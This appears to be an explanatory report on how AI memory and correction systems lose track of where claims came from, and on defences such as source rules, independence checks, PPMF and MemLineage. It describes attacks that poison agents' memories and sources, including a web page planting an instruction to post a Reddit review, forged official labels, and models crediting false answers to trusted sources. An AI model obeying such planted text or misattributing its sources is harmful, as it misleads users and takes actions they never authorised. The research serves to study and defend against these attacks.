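In 2008 Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old, edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon. He added, without a source, that the animal was also called the "Brazilian aardvark", a name he had made up. British newspapers and a book from a university press later used the name. By 2014, when Eric Randall told the story in *The New Yorker*, the Wikipedia article cited a 2010 piece in the *Telegraph* as evidence for it.

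The newspaper piece existed and used the name, so it would have passed a check that the source exists and a check that it supports the claim. A gate that required a second source could easily have found one. To catch the error, the gate would have had to trace where each source got the name. Dates would have helped, because an online search found no use of the name before Breves's edit. But many pages have no reliable date, and newspapers rarely identify which facts they took from Wikipedia.

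A misprint that appears in both reference lists also suggests copying, because two people are unlikely to make the same odd typing error independently. Samsonau cites a 2003 estimate, based on misprints, that authors copied 70% to 90% of citations from other reference lists without reading the original.

A language model may pass on errors in a similar way. Ansari found one of the invented NeurIPS references in an early draft of another paper, whose authors removed it from later versions. Ansari suggests that a model learned the reference from the draft and reproduced it.

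Li and colleagues tested how gates handle two sources with one origin. One AI agent received a false claim in two texts at once. The second text was a word-for-word or reworded copy of the first. In some runs, the reworded copy was also labeled as an official document. The table shows how often the agent then gave the false answer.

| Gate | Word-for-word copy | Reworded copy | Reworded copy labelled official |
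|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 95% | 85% | 85% |
| Majority vote | 88% | 85% | 78% |
| Verifier model | 63% | 67% | 73% |
| Source-type rule | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Independence rule, comparing wording | 0% | 68% | 75% |
| Independence rule, comparing meaning | 0% | 10% | 15% |
| Independence rule, told who copied whom | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first five rows cover four models, with ten runs per model in each column. The last two rows cover only Qwen and Claude Opus 5, so each of their percentages is based on 20 runs.

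The standard independence rule compares wording, so it recognised every word-for-word copy but missed most of the reworded ones. This is a serious weakness, because journalists normally put a story into their own words. The version that compares meaning treats two texts as copies if each implies the other, and it stopped most of the reworded copies too.

Outside the benchmark, comparing meaning could make the gate treat real confirmation as copying. For example, two teachers who visit the Harbour Museum separately might both report that it is open on Mondays, and their messages would imply each other. This error was rare in the benchmark, where the rule accepted 95% of the true claims that had two independent sources.

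As a verifier, Opus 5 did much better than the average in the table, accepting none of the ten false claims with word-for-word copies and one of the ten with reworded copies. But it accepted true claims at the same rates, so it could apparently detect thin evidence but not distinguish true claims from false ones.

### Why independent sources can still be wrong

The last row of the table describes a gate that no company could build. Li and colleagues gave the independence rule their own record of which texts were copies, so it never misjudged whether a source was a copy, and it refused every claim whose second source was one.

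They then tested the rule on false claims backed by two genuinely independent sources. It accepted these in 19 of 20 runs, and accepted true claims with the same support in 18 of 20. Even perfect knowledge of who had copied whom did not help separate true claims from false ones when both had independent support.

People who have never spoken to each other can make the same mistake. Suppose a burst pipe closes the Harbour Museum one Monday. Two teachers turn up separately, find the door locked, and each wrongly tell the assistant that the museum is closed every Monday.

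Two independent sources do usually make a claim more likely. Let $a$ be the chance that a source states the claim if it is true, and $b$ the chance that a source states it if it is false. If the sources are independent, then

$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid \text{both state it})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{both state it})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{2}.$$

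Suppose $a$ is 0.6 and $b$ is 0.2, so that a source is three times as likely to state the claim if it is true than if it is false. If the claim starts with a 50% chance of being true, one source raises this to 75% and a second independent source raises it to 90%. If the second source only copied the first, the probability stays at 75%. A claim that starts at 10% reaches only 50% with two independent sources.

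The second source helps only if $a$ is larger than $b$. For a popular myth, $a$ and $b$ may be nearly equal. Travel bloggers would write that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon whether or not it was, because few of them check. Even ten independent bloggers would then add almost no evidence.

In this comparison, Li and colleagues wrote as many false claims with two independent sources as true ones, so $a$ and $b$ were equal by design. A rule that only counts independent sources couldn't have told the true claims from the false ones. The 19 out of 20 therefore shows the limit of counting sources. It doesn't measure how often two independent sources are wrong in real life, which probably happens much less often for most subjects.

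For a company, it matters how the sources got their information. Reports from two people who read the museum's notice on different days are better evidence than reports from two people who each found a locked door, because the notice states the rule, while a locked door shows only what happened that day.

### Pages that look more authoritative than they are

In February 2026 the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his personal website falsely claiming to be the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), Germain reported that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini and AI Overviews were repeating the claim within a day, but that Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it.

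Germain's site had little standing. He told Scientific American, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that it didn't get much traffic. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, he writes that a growing number of people now influence chatbots' answers in this way.

This was one journalist's informal test, on a subject that probably no other page covered. A false page about a well-known museum would have to compete with the museum's own website. But many corrections concern obscure facts, and a gate that runs its own search could find a planted page just as the chatbots did. It would then put the claim in the shared store, where it could remain after the page is gone.

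The page wasn't presented as official, so a source-type rule should have stopped it. The rule needs some care, because a personal website is a good source for its owner's job or home town, and a gate that accepted people's claims about themselves might also have accepted Germain's claim about his hot dogs. But a contest result is more than a fact about one contestant, so the authority on it would be the organiser.

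A false official label is harder to stop. In Li and colleagues' copy tests, relabelling the reworded copies as official documents raised the source-type rule's false acceptances from none to 35 of 40 runs. The rule relies on the label and doesn't check whether it is accurate.

The benchmark supplied a label with each text, but a real gate has to determine which pages are official. If it relies on a page's design or on the page's description of its publisher, a false page can pass. A safer gate would check who runs the website against a list that people have approved in advance for each subject.

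An approved list will also leave out many small organisations, such as a village clinic, whose own pages are the best source available. Some trusted sites host pages that outsiders can edit, so approval may have to cover only part of a site. Official bodies can also be wrong or slow to update their websites.

Requiring both an official source and an independent one would close some of these gaps, but not all. In Li and colleagues' runs where two independent sources supported a false claim, the second source was labeled official. The source-type rule accepted the claim in 19 of 20 runs, and the independence rule accepted it in 18 of 20. A gate that applied both rules would probably have accepted the claim in most of these runs too.

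No evidence available when such a claim arrives would show that it is false, so the gate has to be able to change its decision later. The benchmark let gates challenge, downgrade or replace stored claims in every round, but none did, and all 1,695 false claims that got into the store stayed there uncorrected. A gate for users' corrections should recheck a stored claim when a new source contradicts it, a journal retracts the paper behind it, or the page it relies on changes.

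## How can a system lose track of where a claim came from?

A misleading citation can reach a gate from outside, or the system can produce one itself. A model may take a claim from one page and credit another, or a program that tidies the store may drop the words "a pupil said" and leave the claim as a plain fact. Either way, the record no longer shows where the claim came from, and rules about source type or independence rely on that record. Research on these failures has tested AI models and agents, not human users' corrections.

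### Taking a claim from one page and crediting another

Suppose a gate searches for the Harbour Museum's hours and gives its verifier model three pages: the museum's own, a tourist site, and a page that wrongly says the museum has closed for good. The model accepts the false claim from the third page but cites the museum's page. A rule that checks only the type of source cited would treat the claim as official.

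*CiteShade* (Guo, 2026) tested how often one bad source can cause this. Each of 100 questions came with three sources, and the model had to cite a source after each claim. With genuine sources, the main test model gave a particular false answer to 1 of the 100 questions. When Guo replaced one of the three sources with a misleading one, that number rose to 68, although the evidence for the right answer was still there. In 13 of those 68 cases, the model credited the false answer to a trusted source that didn't support it.

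The results varied widely across six small open models. Gemma-4-E4B attributed the false answer to the trusted source on 64 of the 100 questions. Qwen2-VL-2B never did, because it rarely produced citations in the required format. The main model got fewer than half the questions right even without the bad source, so stronger models may be harder to mislead.

A model can give a wrong citation even when its sources are genuine. Given three such sources, the main model tested cited the second about four times as often as the first, and changing their order changed which one it cited. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out that a model can also answer from what it learned in training and then add a plausible citation that had no effect on the answer.

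### Would a support check catch the wrong citation?

Guo argues that a support check isn't enough, for two reasons. The first is that it raises false alarms. With no attack under way, a second model checked whether each cited source supported its claim and rejected 29 of the main model's 49 answers with citations. Many of these errors involved sentences like "this information is from source 2", which contain no claim to check.

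The second reason is that the check reads only the cited source. It can show that the museum's page doesn't support the claim, but not which page the claim came from.

Neither reason fully applies to a gate that requires the exact supporting passage. Such a gate can reject a false claim without tracing its origin. If the museum's page has nothing about closing for good, there is no passage to quote. Even Guo's looser check stopped 11 of the 13 wrongly credited answers. The gate also checks a single written claim rather than every sentence of an answer, so it should raise fewer false alarms, although nobody seems to have measured this. As in MemTxn, software should confirm that the quoted words appear on the cited page.

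Requiring a single supporting passage would block some true claims. For example, the closing day of the archive on Mill Street follows only from two texts together. Most of Guo's questions required combining sources in this way, which may explain some of the false alarms. The gate could instead require one passage for each step of such a claim and check whether the steps together lead to the conclusion.

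### Removing one source at a time

To find out which source a model actually used, Guo proposes removing the sources in turn:

1. The model answers with all the sources, and the system notes which one it cites.
2. The system removes one source, runs the model again and measures how much the probabilities of its possible answers change. It then puts the source back and repeats this for each of the others.
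3. It subtracts the change caused by removing the cited source from the largest change that any removal caused.
4. If the difference is above a threshold, the system flags the answer, removes the most influential source and has the model answer again.

In symbols, if $\Delta_i$ is the change from removing source $i$, and $b$ is the cited source, the difference is

$$\text{gap} = \max_i \Delta_i - \Delta_b.$$

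Suppose removing the museum's page changes the answer by 0.2, removing the tourist site changes it by 0.1, and removing the false page changes it by 4. If the model cited the museum, the gap between the largest effect and the cited page's effect is 3.8, so the system would flag the answer. If the model cited the false page, the gap is zero and the false claim would pass, because this test checks only whether the model cited the page that most influenced its answer.

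On the main model, the test flagged 6 of the 13 wrongly credited answers, and 7 remained after the model answered again. It also wrongly flagged about 15% of the answers with citations. It did better against a cruder attack that gave the model explicit instructions, where wrongly credited answers fell from 13 to 3 and the false alarm rate was about 6%.

These modest results partly reflect how Guo counted. In 7 of the 13 cases, the trusted source had the most influence even though it didn't support the answer. The bad source had the most influence in only 5. A gate has to check whether a source supports the answer rather than how much it influenced the answer.

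With three sources, the test takes four runs of the model instead of one, and with ten it would take 11. It also needs the model's probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) describes a version that compares only the answers, collecting four new answers for each piece of information it removes.

The test worked poorly on two models that cite often, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini. Guo sets the threshold so that the test flags only about 5% of answers when there is no attack. But on these models the gap was often large even without an attack, so the threshold was too high to catch any wrongly credited answers. Lowering it to zero produced false alarm rates of 28% to 45%. An attacker who knew about the test could also partly evade it. On the main model, such an attacker raised the number of wrongly credited answers from 13 to 21, and 12 remained after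 the test.

Removing sources one at a time can also miss information that appears in more than one of them. If the museum's page and the tourist site both give the new hours, removing either one may leave the answer unchanged. *Did the Model Use That?* notes a similar problem with information that only reinforces what the model would have said anyway. If a model would already answer that the Great Wall isn't visible from the Moon, removing the encyclopedia article wouldn't change its answer.

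A gate should therefore check the passage first. The removal test is more useful afterwards, when an operator has found a false entry and wants to know which page caused the error.

### How a rumour becomes a fact in storage

In many memory systems, a model rewrites messages as short facts instead of keeping them word for word, and later merges similar facts. "I think the museum might open on Mondays now" can become "The Harbour Museum is open on Mondays", which looks the same as a fact copied from the museum's website.

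Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested this with an invented employee, Alice, and an AI agent that decides which requests for access to grant. Someone mentions in passing that Alice was promoted to administrator, which is false. Mem0 and another memory product, LangMem, stored the claim as a plain fact in every test, while a store that kept the original wording never did.

The wording of the stored note strongly affected which requests the agent granted. When the note simply stated that Alice was an administrator, all five models granted every request that this would justify. Adding "a user states" barely changed the result for four of them, but adding "probably" cut the share of requests that the models wrongly granted from 81% to between 0% and 40%.

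Most models treated "reportedly" like a plain statement, while "recorded but never verified" nearly eliminated wrong decisions. A separate "unverified" tag on a plainly worded note was less reliable, with models still granting 28% to 52% of requests. A shared store that keeps unconfirmed reports should therefore include "Nobody has confirmed this" in the note itself, since "A teacher reported" may not be enough.

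When a stronger warning in the prompt told the models not to trust the memory, they stopped granting requests based on false notes, but they also refused to decide when the note was correct. When Kwon also gave three models a reliable staff directory, they decided correctly every time. These were small, constructed tests, and three of the five models date from 2024.

*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found the same kind of loss in newer models. The researchers wrote 350 pairs of conversations. In one conversation of each pair, the user stated something directly, such as "I live in Seattle". In the other, the same claim came from a source that couldn't speak for the user, such as a third party's report. They tested seven models with seven sets of instructions for writing memories, most of them based on existing products.

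In 48 of the 49 combinations, the system gave some claims more authority than their source justified. The exception stored none of the claims from unsuitable sources. On average, the systems stored 26% of such claims, and about two-thirds of those lost the limits their source should have placed on them.

More detailed instructions made the models much less likely to overstate a claim's authority. When Zhan and colleagues told the models only which claim to keep, the models gave 55.8% of these claims too much authority. When they also told the models to record who had said it, how certain it was and whether the user had endorsed it, this fell to 9.9%, and the models stored almost as many claims as before.

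An ordinary software bug can also erase provenance. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a system that merged similar notes and rebuilt their records from a fixed list of fields. It silently dropped any field not on the list, including the number of notes that supported each merged note. Another bug counted the same supporting note twice, which could make one source look like two under an independence rule. The developers now run an automatic test that checks that merging preserves these details.

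### A claim is only as trusted as its weakest source

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, propose a rule to stop rewriting from adding authority. A stored claim $q$ may have no more authority than the least trusted source that supports it:

$$\text{authority}(q) \le \min_i\, \text{authority}(o_i),$$

where $o_1, o_2, \ldots$ are the supporting sources. Their system, PPMF, ranks sources from unknown origin at the bottom, through outside sources such as web pages, trusted tools and the user's history, to things the user has explicitly confirmed and, at the top, the system itself. The software assigns these ranks according to how the information arrived. Text that merely claims to be "user-confirmed" gains nothing.

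In one test, a web page contained a note telling the agent to resume "workflow PM-A011", which would post a review on Reddit, whenever it did related tasks. The rewritten memory mentioned the task and the workflow but not the web page, so it looked like part of the user's own history. Without protection, the agent posted the review. With PPMF, the memory kept the rank of a web page, and PPMF blocked the post because posting requires the user's confirmation.

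The weaker source would still have determined the rank even if the user's history had also mentioned the workflow. The rank can rise only if the system records a confirmation from the same user for that action.

In 30 written attack scenarios, 93% of the attacks succeeded without a defence and none succeeded with PPMF, which also allowed all 12 legitimate actions. On a test website where actions had real effects, PPMF stopped all 20 attacks and allowed all five legitimate actions. Keeping the source only in the memory's text didn't work. When a smaller model wrote the memories, 97% of attacks in the written scenarios still succeeded.

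The perfect scores came from tests that supplied correct labels, so they show that the software enforces its rule when its labels are right. Xu and colleagues also tried damaging the labels. When they removed 20% of the source labels, no attack succeeded, but the share of legitimate actions that went through fell to 81%. When they forged 10% of the confirmations, about 9% of attacks succeeded.

Zhan and colleagues also found that labels outside the text help. In their full test, a model picked the message each memory came from, and software turned the sender's role into a label. Unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to zero, while the success rate on permitted tasks stayed at about 40%.

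### Following the links between notes

Taking the lowest rank can be too strict if the system counts every page the model had open as a source. *Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a system that estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much each earlier note influenced a new one. Distrust passes from the old note to the new one only if this estimate is above a threshold.

Suppose the pupil's claim about the Great Wall goes into a revision sheet, which leads to a quiz, an answer key, a summary and finally a lesson plan. If the estimated influence starts at 0.9 and shrinks by 30% at each step, the five links have weights of

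$$0.9,\quad 0.63,\quad 0.44,\quad 0.31,\quad 0.22.$$

With a threshold of 0.3, distrust reaches the summary but not the lesson plan. The system treats any note without a strong link to another as trusted, so it would trust the lesson plan even if the plan repeated the myth word for word. In a simulation by Ouyang and Hou with the same weights, the warning disappeared after five steps at 0.3 but remained at 0.1.

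The system also signs each note cryptographically to show who wrote it. Signatures alone stopped only one of three types of scripted attack, because an agent can properly sign a summary of a false page. Signatures and links together stopped all three. In small trials with real models, GPT-5.3-Codex carried out the attacker's action in 5 of 20 runs without the defence and in none of 20 with it. With so few runs, the true rate with the defence could be as high as 16%.

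The links between notes and their sources offer no protection if the system fails to record them. When an agent saved a note without listing the untrusted page it had used, the attack succeeded. A stricter setting blocks sensitive actions based on any note without a recorded origin, but it also blocked a legitimate reminder that the user had written directly.

### What changes when the rule governs facts

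PPMF and MemLineage protect an agent's actions, such as sending money or deleting files. They let the agent read untrusted memories, and MemLineage explicitly allows it to use them to answer harmless questions. When many people share an assistant, the main harm is a false answer. PPMF could stop the pupil's claim from triggering a payment while the assistant went on telling other pupils that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. A system meant to protect facts therefore has to apply its rule when it stores a claim or uses it in an answer.

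The ranking of sources also has to change. PPMF ranks a user's confirmation near the top. That suits a payment from the user's account, but not a claim about the Great Wall, which the pupil would sincerely confirm whether or not it was true. For factual claims, the ranking should depend on the subject, as it does under a source-type rule. A claim should rise in rank when new evidence for it passes a support check, not when a user approves it.

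Taking the lowest rank also causes a problem when each source supports the claim independently. Suppose an official page has a rank of 3 and a user's word has a rank of 1. If the museum's page lists it as open on Mondays and a teacher agrees, the claim gets a rank of 1. The page alone would have earned it a 3, so the teacher's agreement makes the claim look weaker.

The lowest rank is right when the claim needs every source. If an official page says that the archive has moved to Mill Street, but only a teacher says that the building closes on Fridays, then the archive's closing day rests on the teacher's word. A gate could combine the two cases by finding each set of sources that is enough to establish the claim, taking the lowest rank within each set, and keeping the best result:

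$$\text{rank}(q) = \max_{S}\; \min_{s \in S}\; \text{rank}(s).$$

The museum's hours then get a 3 and the archive's closing day gets a 1. But a model's citation errors matter more in this version, because wrongly crediting a claim to one official page is enough to raise it to the top. The gate should count a source only after finding the supporting passage in it. It would still need to look for evidence against the claim, since a high rank shows only that a good source supports it.

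PPMF blocks an important action when there is no record of where the supporting memory came from. For a fact, the gate can instead look for evidence again and treat the claim as unverified in the meantime. Trusting notes without strong links, as MemLineage does, would be risky here because an error could reach many users before anyone noticed.

No one seems to have published a test of a rule like this on users' factual corrections. The closest system is probably MEMIR, from *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026). MEMIR records where each claim came from and decides for each one whether the agent may treat it as fact. It did better than earlier memory systems on two long-term memory benchmarks, but those results don't show how well it would keep out false corrections. Wang and colleagues found that none of the benchmarks they reviewed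 follows provenance through every stage, from the original source to the final answer.
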